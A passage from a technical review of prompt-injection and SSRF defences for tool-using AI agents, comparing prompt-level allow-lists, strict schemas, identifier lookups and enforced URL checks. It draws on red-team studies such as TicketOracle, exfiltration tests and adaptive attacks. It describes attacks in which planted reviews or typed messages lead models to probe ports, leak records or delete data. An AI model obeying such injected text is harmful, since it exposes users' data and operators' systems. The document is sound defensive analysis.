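where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of states and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, even the best observer is wrong 1% of the time. For embeddings, some overlap is certain in an ordinary model, since developers and strangers both use words such as "the". In later layers, where each state also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. This is a weak point, because training and separate embeddings are attempts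 to reduce it.

Pant and colleagues argue more convincingly that good results in training cannot guarantee good behaviour on every version of a request. Training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can express the same request in an unlimited number of ways, for instance by altering characters or adding meaningless text. This argument does not show how often a model will fail. As they acknowledge, it also does not apply to systems in which a separate program decides whether to allow a tool call.

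The two positions are largely compatible. Guo and colleagues show that training can make overrides much rarer, but do not claim to have eliminated them. Whether overrides are then rare enough depends partly on how many attempts an attacker gets.

### What repetition does to a low failure rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

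```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. If training cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%.

Data from Guo and colleagues allow a rough check of this formula. They paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini, offered bonuses for success, and let them refine their messages after each failure. The table applies the formula to the average number of attempts.

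| Model | Success per attempt | Average attempts per task | Formula: at least one success | Measured: tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.5% | 33 | 39% | 36% |
| Retrained | 0.4% | 52 | 19% | 12% |
| Retrained, with a second check by the same model | 0.2% | 43 | 8% | 7% |

The formula somewhat overestimates the attackers' success, probably because some tasks were much harder than others and one person's repeated attempts are not independent. Still, attackers broke about one task in eight, even though only 0.4% of attempts succeeded.

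Repeating an attack within one conversation can even work against the attacker. When Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian repeated an attack ten times in the same chat, Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer. An attacker can avoid this by starting a new chat. With a planted review, every visitor who asks about the concert starts a new attempt without further effort from the attacker. But these attempts may still not be independent, since a given text may work on a given model nearly every time or almost never.

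A persistent attacker will therefore search for a text that works. Guo and colleagues simulated this by training another model to attack the retrained GPT-5 Mini, rewarding it for each rule it got GPT-5 Mini to break. The attacking model's success rate was low at first but rose as training continued, though more slowly when a second check screened the answers. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their methods, so defenders can treat failed tool calls as an early warning.

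## How often prompt-level restrictions held in tests

Few researchers have tested a system prompt that lists the permitted addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did so on a small scale in April 2026. Others have tested related defences, such as a general instruction to ignore commands in web pages, or measured how well models resist injection without any special rule. Attackers' success rates in these tests range from zero to over 95%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how hard the attackers tried and what the researchers counted as an attempt.

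### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried five attacks on TicketOracle. In four of them, the attacker typed a message into the chat:

- The port probe told the assistant to contact a numbered port on the server, which would reveal whether a program was listening there.
- The data leak told it to fetch the administrative service's user records.
- The data change told it to open an address that deletes a user or an event.
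- The blind data change did the same through an address that returns an empty response.

The fifth attack was the planted review.

The tests included ten attempts with each attack on each of seven models, at the default settings of the gateway that served the models. The table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded. All columns except the last are for the plain system prompt, which contained no restrictions.

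| Model | Port probe | Data leak | Data change | Blind data change | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder (480B) | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss (120B) | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
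| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain prompt, 143 of the 280 typed attacks succeeded. Llama carried out every attack it received, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian think newer models have stricter safeguards against hostile messages, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also a recent flagship, changed data in all ten attempts.

With the hardened prompt, none of the typed attacks worked on any model.

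For every attack except the blind one, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian counted a success only if the assistant both fetched the attacker's address and repeated the returned data in its reply. This criterion suits the theft of records, because the attacker reads the reply. It suits deletions less well, because an assistant that deleted a user without mentioning it would count as having resisted. For the blind attack, they instead looked for the request in the server's log. Checking the log for every attack would have shown whether the server sent requests in any of the tests recorded as zeros in the table.

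On four models, the blind attack succeeded less often than the ordinary data change, even though its success criterion was easier to meet. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note the pattern but do not explain it. The wording of the messages may have caused it.

### How much the TicketOracle results can support

The typed attacks provide the best evidence for writing an allow-list into the prompt. At least one attempt succeeded in 16 of the 28 combinations of model and attack with the plain prompt, and in none with the hardened prompt. Even if each combination counts as a single observation, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

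However, the attacker may not have tried hard to get around the list. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the false notice about an extended allow-list only for the planted review, so the chat and review results could differ because of what the text claimed as well as how it arrived. A visitor who typed the same notice into the chat might have had more success than one who claimed that the assistant was in maintenance mode. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also don't state how many typed attacks they made against the hardened prompt.

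Five of the models never obeyed the planted review with either prompt, so their results are not evidence that the hardened prompt works. These five include Qwen and DeepSeek, which obeyed almost everything an attacker typed. Only the results for Llama and GPT-oss can show an effect of the hardened prompt, and one of these models obeyed the review more often with it while the other obeyed less often.

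Even for these two models, the hardened condition changed both the prompt and the review, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian added a notice to the review to defeat the list. Llama's rise from six to ten may therefore come from a more persuasive review rather than from the prompt. GPT-oss may have fallen from five to zero because the list protected it or because the notice made the review look suspicious. Testing both versions of the review with both prompts would separate these explanations.

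The numbers are also small. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a difference at least this large would arise if the successes had fallen at random between the two conditions. Llama had 16 successes and 4 failures in 20 attempts, and all the failures fell in one condition. GPT-oss had 5 successes, also all in one condition. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k items from n, the two-sided probabilities are

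```
Llama:    2 × C(10,4) / C(20,4) = 2 × 210 / 4,845  ≈ 0.09
GPT-oss:  2 × C(10,5) / C(20,5) = 2 × 252 / 15,504 ≈ 0.03
```

Llama's rise could be due to chance by the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-oss's fall passes that threshold, but not after a standard correction for comparing seven models, which lowers the threshold to about 0.007. With twenty attempts per condition and the same success rates, Llama's p-value would have been about 0.003.

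A score of zero out of ten is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model obeys a hostile review with probability *p*, the chance that it resists ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The largest *p* that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

```
(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26
```

A model that obeys the review one time in four could plausibly score zero. A tester would need about 300 attempts with no successes to bring the upper limit down to 1%. The same method gives a lower limit of 74% for Llama's true rate with the hardened prompt.

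All of these figures assume independent attempts, but the attempts in TicketOracle were not independent. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran each set of ten in a single conversation, so the model could read its earlier answers before giving the next one. Lei and colleagues found that one out-of-scope answer makes another more likely, which suggests how this could distort the results. Of the 28 scores for typed attacks in the table, 23 are zero or ten. The models may be consistent, or the first answer in each conversation may have determined the other nine. In the worst case, each score represents only one independent observation, and a single resisted attack is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%.

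Despite these problems, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's main conclusion still holds that the list, the identifiers and the refusal instruction together were not enough to keep Llama away from an unlisted address. A single successful attack would establish this. Their data do not show that the hardening "amplified" the attack on Llama, as they also claim.

The data also do not fit the paper's claim that the list catches forbidden URLs before the model can act on them, since such a filter would also have stopped Llama. The zeros for typed attacks therefore show how seven models responded to particular messages, and another model or message could give a different result.

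Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian have released the application, so others can repeat the tests with a new conversation for each attempt.

### A prompt rule and an enforced list against the same attack

TicketOracle had no version with a check in code, so it cannot show how much better such a check would have done than a prompt-level restriction. Lan and colleagues at eBay compared the two in their study of agents that leak secrets while summarising web pages.

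The agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small model running on the researchers' own computer. The main experiment varied where the hostile instruction appeared (title, metadata, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all.

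When the instruction was to send the whole secret in one request, the agent made a request in 97–100% of runs. Splitting the secret reduced this to 60–90%, probably because the model had to keep track of several steps. The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user showed no sign of the attack. Checking only the replies, as TicketOracle mostly did, would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

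For split secrets, Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of runs and in the first three requests in 16%. These figures contain an error, because under their definition the first three requests include the first, so the three-request figure cannot be lower.

They then compared defences against one version of the attack, in which the instruction was in the body of the page and the secret was sent whole. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

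| Defence | Agent attempted the request | Request left the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Delimiters around the web page | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and delimiters | 57% | 57% |
| Enforced list of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Enforced filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Enforced filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
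| Enforced filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The model was instructed never to follow commands in web content and to treat that content as data. The instruction listed no addresses, so it was less specific than TicketOracle's hardened prompt, but it still reduced successful attacks from 30 to 20 in 30 runs. A drop that large would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. With only 30 runs, however, the attack's true success rate with this instruction could be anywhere from about 47% to 83%. Adding delimiters to the instruction lowered the count from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and delimiters alone had no effect.

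With a list of permitted domains in place, the model still wrote the attacker's address into a tool call in all 30 runs, just as it did with no defence, but the software blocked every call. The list prevented the deception from having any consequences, even though the model was as easy to deceive as before.

Thirty runs without a leak are ordinarily consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 10%. That limit matters less for a check in code, which gives the same answer every time it sees the same address, so the remaining uncertainty is about addresses that weren't tested. Lan and colleagues deliberately chose a domain that no reasonable list would include, and they warn that an attacker could instead use a compromised site on a permitted domain.

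The results for the content filters are harder to believe. The agent never tried to send the secret when the filter for random-looking values was on, although it tried every time without a defence. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such values while the filter is active. But they describe these defences as checks that run when the tool executes, and a model cannot react to a check that leaves no trace in its context.

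The thresholds don't explain the result either. The filter blocks values that are longer than ten characters and have an entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the characters are) above 4 bits per character. The sample key that Lan and colleagues use elsewhere to illustrate splitting has an entropy of about 3.85 bits per character, so the filter would not block it.

The results for the sensitive-word filter have a similar problem, since it recorded attempts in only 7 of 30 runs. Lan and colleagues think the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret, but then the filter would have missed it and the data would have left the system, and none did. Perhaps the software discarded some calls before counting them, or the prompt differed between conditions. Until someone explains the missing attempts, the absence of leaks under these two filters is poor evidence that they work.

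The filter for suspicious addresses blocks any address whose path contains certain words, including "collect". The paper's example attacks have that word in their paths, so the filter probably did better in the tests than it would against a real attacker, who could choose another word.

Lan and colleagues describe the setup as favourable to the attacker. They placed the secret directly in the model's context, gave the agent a minimal system prompt and inserted the web page without cleaning it. The attacker's one disadvantage was that the researchers used simple, openly worded instructions and did not refine them. They argue that larger models might do worse because such models follow instructions more reliably. However, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in TicketOracle, which gives some reason to doubt this. The 67% figure is therefore not a good estimate for a current commercial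 assistant. The contrast between the prompt rule and the enforced list is more likely to apply to such assistants, because the list did not depend on how well the model resisted.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In both of these experiments, the attacker wrote a text in advance and did not change it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let the attacker adapt to the defence. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its developer's rules. For most of these defences, the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

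Nasr and colleagues automated their attacks with a program that proposed several hostile texts, tried them on the defended model and scored the results. The program kept the most promising texts, had a language model write variations of them, and repeated the process. In another version, they used the scores to train the attacking model. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

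Two of the defences against injection only changed the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to set the trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks with injected instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Human attackers found 265 successful injections against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. Much the same kinds of attack worked with and without the defences.

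One successful attack presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the model is still working on that request. Nasr and colleagues also recall that early developers switched browsing off with a line in the prompt, and attackers learned to switch it back on with another line. The false notice in the TicketOracle review is a more elaborate version of the same trick.

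The 1% figure is for texts written without this defence in mind, while the 95% is, in effect, how often a search finds a working text after many attempts. The 1% is the better guide if an attacker posts a single review on the ticket site and leaves. If the attacker can experiment first, perhaps on a copy of the assistant with the same model and a similar prompt, the 95% is closer.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers considerable advantages. They set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, however much computing that took. In the tests of detectors, which are separate models that screen text for injections, the attacking program could also see the detector's confidence score, whereas an attacker on a real website would usually see only the replies.

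Defences other than prompts also failed. Against Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. On a selected subset of tasks, the search succeeded on 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test can prove a defence secure, and that small tests with fixed attacks are especially misleading.

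TicketOracle was a small test with fixed attacks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not refine their attack messages against the newer models, since they were not trying to develop new jailbreaks. No attack succeeded against GPT-oss with the hardened prompt, but this shows only that the model resisted one particular review. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was a URL allow-list, and nobody has yet reported how TicketOracle's hardened prompt would hold up against an adaptive search for attacks.

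### What system cards count as an attempt

The newest figures come from system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that developers publish with their models. The tests measure how well a model resists hostile instructions in general, and none includes a URL allow-list. The results therefore give only a rough limit on how far a developer can rely on a model to apply such a list. The table shows results from cards published in 2026. Where a cell gives two attempt counts, the rates are in the same order.

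| Model and test | What the rate counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | Scenarios broken within 1 and 15 attempts | 0.2%, 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | Scenarios broken within 1 and 15 attempts | 0.5%, 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | Scenarios broken within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated attacks | Individual queries to the model | 0.21% |
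| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, no safeguards | Individual attempts | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, with safeguards | Individual attempts | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | Attacks successful within 1 and 200 attempts | 17.8%, 78.6% |

Gray Swan is a security company that runs public prompt-injection contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one large contest. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Gray Swan turns successful entries into a benchmark for coding agents, tool-using agents and agents that operate a computer.

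Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results on this benchmark, in which Claude Opus 5 was the most robust model tested. Attacks on Muse Spark, the best model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. For Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the success rate rose more slowly with repeated attempts than it would have if attempts were independent. Opus 4.8's rate was 0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% after 15, while independent attempts would have produced about 7%. The likely reason, as in Guo and colleagues' test with human attackers, is that some targets are much harder to break than others.

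The 8.5% figure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is for a version of the model with safeguards switched on, tested against 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests in the first half of 2026. It is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the two companies cannot have run identical tests. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol is 20.0% in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The 8.5% and 2.0% figures also both come from attacks that people had already written, and Nasr and colleagues' work suggests that an attacker who adapted to either model would succeed more often.

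OpenAI's own automated test found a much lower failure rate, partly because it averages over individual queries. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% before. At a failure rate of 0.21% per query, an attacker making 15 independent attempts would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacks also come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose approach OpenAI uses to train Astra, so they may resemble attacks Astra has already learned to resist.

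The same card gives 99.99% for direct attacks. The previous generation showed a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded through the chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content. The pattern was reversed for Qwen and DeepSeek in TicketOracle, where they obeyed typed attacks and ignored the review.

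Anthropic's browser tests, described in its report of results for Claude Opus 4.5, use an adaptive attacker that gets 100 attempts in each simulated web environment. The success rate is the share of encountered attacks that worked, so attacks on pages the agent never opens do not lower it. The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones.

For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat distinguishes the share of attempts that succeeded from the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. The second measure is stricter because a single success in an environment counts against the model. In this test, the safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%. Anyone who uses the model without Anthropic's browser product may not have these safeguards.

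The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. By the calculation used for TicketOracle, this result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. That limit applies only to scenarios like those Anthropic chose, and a determined attacker will look for different ones.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show most clearly how much the setting matters. The model scored zero throughout TicketOracle and, according to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

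About a fifth of the attacks in the graphical interface were still failing after 200 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded by the 25th. The 17.8% average must therefore combine cases where attacks succeeded quickly with cases where they almost never did. A developer cannot tell from the average which group the ticket site would fall into, and ten attempts in one chat would not be enough to find out.

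## Passing an identifier instead of a URL

The TicketOracle attacks all relied on `fetch_event_data` accepting any URL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a different design, in which the model only names an event and the application decides which address to contact. They did not build or test it, but most of its protection comes from ordinary code, so its effects are easier to predict than a prompt's.

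### From an identifier to a request

On the ticket site, the developer would replace `fetch_event_data` with two tools, `get_event` and `get_reviews`. Each takes an event identifier such as `metallica`. The code behind `get_reviews` might work like this:

```
1. Receive event_id from the tool call.
2. Stop unless it is text of 1 to 40 characters, all from a-z, 0-9 and "-".
3. Find the event with this identifier in the database. Stop if there is none.
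4. Stop unless the current visitor may see this event.
5. Take the identifier stored in the database and encode it for use in a URL.
6. Insert it in https://tickets.example/events/{event-id}/reviews
7. Send a GET request to that address.
```

The address in step 6 is a fixed template with one blank. Step 5 encodes characters that have a special meaning in URLs, so a slash becomes `%2F` and no longer separates two parts of a path. If the code stops at any step, the tool returns the same "unknown event" message, so it doesn't reveal whether an unannounced concert is in the database.

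The table follows two values through the steps: a valid identifier and a URL on 127.0.0.1 that a hostile review has caused the model to supply instead. The code rejects the URL at the format check. The URL's remaining entries show what each later step would do if the developer had left out the earlier ones.

| Step | `metallica` | URL on 127.0.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the value | Text | Text |
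| Check type and format | Passes | Fails because of the colon, slashes and dots |
| Look it up | Finds one event | Would find no event |
| Check the visitor's right | Passes, since the event is public | Would have no event to check |
| Encode | No change | Would turn the colon and slashes into codes |
| Insert in the template | Address of the Metallica reviews | Would give a nonexistent page on the ticket site |
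| Send | Returns the reviews | Would return a "not found" error |

Step 5 uses the identifier stored in the database, so the model's output only selects a row, and none of its text ends up in the address. If the site has 500 events, the two tools can request a total of 1,000 addresses, and even an attacker who controls the model completely can only choose among those. This holds only if the developer removes the old tool, `fetch_event_data`. Otherwise, an attacker can write a review that instructs the model to use that tool instead.

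### Three kinds of identifier validation

"Identifier validation" can refer to a list in the system prompt, a list in the tool's definition or a lookup on the server. A list in the system prompt makes the model less likely to pass an unlisted identifier but doesn't prevent it.

A tool's definition includes a schema, a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. The schema can contain an enumeration, which lists every permitted value of an argument. For the ticket assistant it might be:

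```
"event_id": { "type": "string", "enum": ["metallica", "bjork", "radiohead"] }
```

The enumeration in the tool definition may not be an enforced restriction. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI's software inserts tool definitions into the system message in a format the model learned in training. Without further measures, the enumeration is therefore another list in the prompt, which the model follows on what the guide calls a "best-effort" basis.

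Strict mode changes this. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes how its software turns the schema into a grammar and restricts the model to tokens that can continue a valid tool call. If *A* is the set of tokens allowed at some point, the usual way to do this is to change each token's probability as follows:

```
new p(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(a) over all a in A)    if t is in A
new p(t) = 0                                       otherwise
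```

Suppose a hostile review has raised the probability that the model starts the identifier with "http" to 98%. The other 2% is split between `metallica` (1.5%), `bjork` (0.4%) and `radiohead` (0.1%), treating each name as one token. A constraint that allows only these names raises their probabilities to 75%, 20% and 5%, and reduces the probability of a URL to zero. The review still influences the model as much as before, but the model can't output the forbidden address in this argument.

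The constraint also forces the model, once it has begun a tool call, to choose a listed event even if none fits the visitor's question. A developer can reduce wrong choices by adding a value such as `none`.

Developers can also lose strict mode without noticing. If a request to OpenAI's newer Responses API doesn't mention strict mode, the API tries to convert the schema into a compatible form and use strict mode. If it can't, it falls back to best effort and reports this in a field of the response. The older Chat Completions API uses best effort by default. If a fine-tuned model makes several tool calls at once, strict mode is off for those calls. Requesting strict mode explicitly is safer, because OpenAI then rejects an incompatible schema with an error.

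Even in strict mode, a response may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its length limit, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. Software should discard a truncated call rather than try to repair it. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of enumerated values. The errors usually affect the first letter of a word after a space, so `metallica` should rarely become `Metallica`, but Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing values. On the ticket site, the code could convert the value to lower case before checking its format.

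Large catalogues may not fit in an enumeration. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* gives a limit of 1,000 enumerated values per schema. If one argument has more than 250 values, their combined length cannot exceed 15,000 characters. An identifier that includes the city and date, such as `metallica-athens-2026-06-12`, has 27 characters, so about 555 identifiers of that length would fit. A larger site could add a search tool that returns a few matching identifiers and have the server check the one the model picks.

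The server's lookup doesn't depend on the provider's settings or on how the model arrived at the value. It also uses the current catalogue, whereas an enumeration is a copy that may still include a concert the site removed an hour ago.

| Validation | What applies it | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| List in the prompt | The model | Nothing | Injected text can override it |
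| Enumeration in strict mode | The provider's software | A completed call contains a listed value, apart from capitalisation | The list may be out of date or include items the visitor may not see |
| Lookup on the server | The site's own code | The item exists when the request is made | The visitor may have no right to the item |

Both companies advertise strict schemas as a way to avoid validating and retrying model output. That is reasonable for malformed arguments, such as the text "two" where a program expects the number 2, but a strict schema doesn't replace the lookup. None of the three kinds of validation establishes who is making the request.

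### A valid identifier that belongs to someone else

The check in step 4 is barely needed for the Metallica concert, because anyone may read about it. It becomes essential if the developer lets the assistant answer questions about orders, because a visitor can then supply an order number that has the right format and exists in the database but belongs to another customer.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real case that Sumit Shah reported in November 2025. A shop's chatbot extracted an order number from the customer's message and passed it to a lookup function, which returned the order without checking whether the customer had placed it or was logged in. Shah obtained other customers' email addresses and delivery details, sometimes for several orders in one message.

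Order numbers had a fixed group of letters and six digits, so there were only a million possibilities, and the chatbot didn't limit the number of questions. At one question per second, an attacker could try every number in less than twelve days. If the shop issued numbers in sequence, an attacker could find valid ones sooner by placing an order and starting near its number.

The messages were close to ordinary customer questions, though Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian label them prompt injection. The one they reproduce uses an odd synonym for "email address", perhaps to get around a rule in the chatbot's prompt. Otherwise the chatbot was doing its job. Better resistance to injection would not have fixed the flaw, and neither would a list of all valid order numbers, because the stolen number would have been on it.

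The missing step is object-level authorisation, a check that this user may access this particular item. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* describes the same flaw in ordinary web interfaces, where attackers replace the identifier of their own resource with someone else's. Security engineers also call it an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The remedy is to search only among the current user's items:

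```
find the order where  order number = value supplied by the model
               and    customer     = account logged in to this session
```

The software has to take the account from the login session. If the model supplied the customer's name as another argument, a visitor could claim to be someone else. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the software already knows. If a customer has already chosen an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no order number from the model, and the code should add it so that injected text has no argument to change.

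*TRA-2026-35* (2026), from the security company Tenable, reports a similar failure in a Yuma AI chatbot that several online shops use. The chatbot disclosed a customer's purchases and delivery address to anyone who entered the customer's email address or an order number. Tenable lists no known solution. Longer order numbers would not have been enough, since many people may know a customer's email address.

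Unpredictable identifiers are harder to guess, but people can forward, publish or leak them. In 2026, GitHub Security Lab found that Spree, a program for running online shops, showed completed guest orders to anyone with the order number. Spree has no guest account to check, so it gives each order a separate token, but the page that showed these orders did not require the token.

Authorisation also has to cover requests that never pass through the model. In ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, researchers examined Olivia, a chatbot that McDonald's used for job applications. Their test application was numbered about 64 million. When they sent a lower number directly to the interface that supplied applicants' details, it returned another person's contact information, which a rule in Olivia's prompt would not have prevented.

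### Characters that change the path

A fixed template protects the path only if the inserted value can't change the rest of it. In a URL path, two dots between slashes mean "go up one level", and a question mark ends the path. A value containing these characters can therefore send the request to a different part of the site and keep the rest of the template out of the path.

This happened in FastMCP, a library that connects models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. One of its components reads a description of a web service and offers the service's functions to models. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-338* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, explains that this component inserted values into path templates without encoding them. A standard Python function then interpreted any instructions in those values to move up a level in the path. An attacker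 who controlled one value could reach other parts of the same service, including administrative functions that the developer had never offered to the model.

The requests also carried the login credentials that the developer had given FastMCP, so the service treated them as authorised. OSV's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and lists all versions before 3.2.0 as affected. The template fixed the host, so the attacker could not change it, but this offered little protection when the same host also ran the administrative functions.

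The recommended fix is to encode every value before inserting it. This handles slashes and question marks, but the Python function in the published fix leaves dots unchanged, so a value of just two dots would still move the request up one level. The ticket site's format check rejects dots, and its lookup would find no event with that name. A general library such as FastMCP can't perform the lookup because it has no list of valid identifiers, so developers who use it have to add one.

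### Valid requests with harmful results

A request that passes every check can still do damage if it changes data. An attacker can't use the two new tools to reach the TicketOracle address that deletes a user, because both templates lead to pages that only display information.

The protection weakens if the developer later adds a tool that cancels orders. A hostile review might tell the assistant to cancel the visitor's order. The order exists and belongs to the visitor, so the lookup and the authorisation check both succeed. Neither check tests whether the visitor wanted to cancel. The developer can keep such tools away from the assistant or require the visitor to confirm the cancellation outside the chat.

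The new design also leaves the content of the reviews unchanged. Given a valid identifier, `get_reviews` still returns the hostile review along with the others, and that review contains the false notice that worked on Llama 3.3. If the model follows the notice and tries to supply the administrative address, either strict mode prevents it from writing the address or the format check rejects it.

The injected text can still affect everything else the model does. It may lead the assistant to report that the concert is cancelled, recommend a fraudulent ticket seller, look up a different event or use other tools, if it has any. Encoding and lookups apply only to the values the model sends out, so they cannot make the returned text trustworthy.

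### The cost of a closed catalogue

The method works when the developer knows in advance what the agent may request. Concerts, orders, products and internal documents all fit because each has a database entry. But every new kind of page needs its own template and tool, and having many tools causes other problems. OpenAI suggests offering a model fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, and Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request.

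An agent for open web research cannot work this way. If a visitor asks what newspapers wrote about the Metallica tour, the useful addresses aren't in the ticket site's database, and the developer cannot list them in advance. The software could number the results of a web search and let the model request one by its number. This would stop the model from composing an address, but the lookup would guarantee only that the address came from the search results, which can include an attacker's page. The agent also couldn't follow a link inside an article unless the software numbered those links too.

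## URL allow-lists enforced in code and on the network

An agent that follows links on web pages needs a tool that accepts URLs. Suppose the ticket site's developer wants the assistant to read tour news from two outside sites, `magazine.example` and `www.venue.example`. The assistant still uses `get_event` and `get_reviews` to answer questions about events, and a new tool, `read_page`, fetches pages from the two sites. The tool's code has to check every address the model supplies before the server contacts it.

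### The checking procedure

OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), its guidance on SSRF, advises developers to check a URL's scheme (the part before the first colon, such as "https"), port and destination against a list of permitted values. It also warns about redirects and about addresses that change between the check and the request. The procedure below puts this advice in order and adds some details. Its limits on time, size and redirects are only examples.

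1. Parse the URL once into scheme, host, port, path and query. Stop if it is malformed, contains a backslash, space or control character, or has a user name before the host.
2. Normalise the parts. Convert the scheme and host to lower case, convert international characters in the host to their standard ASCII form, remove any final dot, and fill in the default port.
3. Stop unless the scheme is https and the port is 443.
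4. Stop unless the host is identical to an entry on the allow-list.
5. Look up all the host's numeric IP addresses in the domain name system (DNS).
6. Stop if any of them is loopback, private, link-local or otherwise not public.
7. Connect to one of the checked addresses without looking up the name again, and verify that the server has a valid certificate for the host.
8. Send a GET request without cookies or login credentials. Stop reading after ten seconds or one megabyte.
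9. If the response is a redirect, return to step 1 with the new address. Stop after three redirects.

Here is what happens when the model supplies `HTTPS://Magazine.Example/tours/metallica`. The IP address comes from a range reserved for documentation and stands in for a public one.

```
1  Parse       HTTPS | Magazine.Example | no port | /tours/metallica
2  Normalise   https | magazine.example | 443 | /tours/metallica
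3  Scheme      https on port 443: continue
4  Host        on the list: continue
5  Look up     203.0.113.20
6  Address     public: continue
7  Connect     to 203.0.113.20, certificate valid for magazine.example
8  Send        GET /tours/metallica
9  Redirect    to https://www.magazine.example/tours/metallica
1  Parse       start again with the new address
4  Host        www.magazine.example is not on the list: stop
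```

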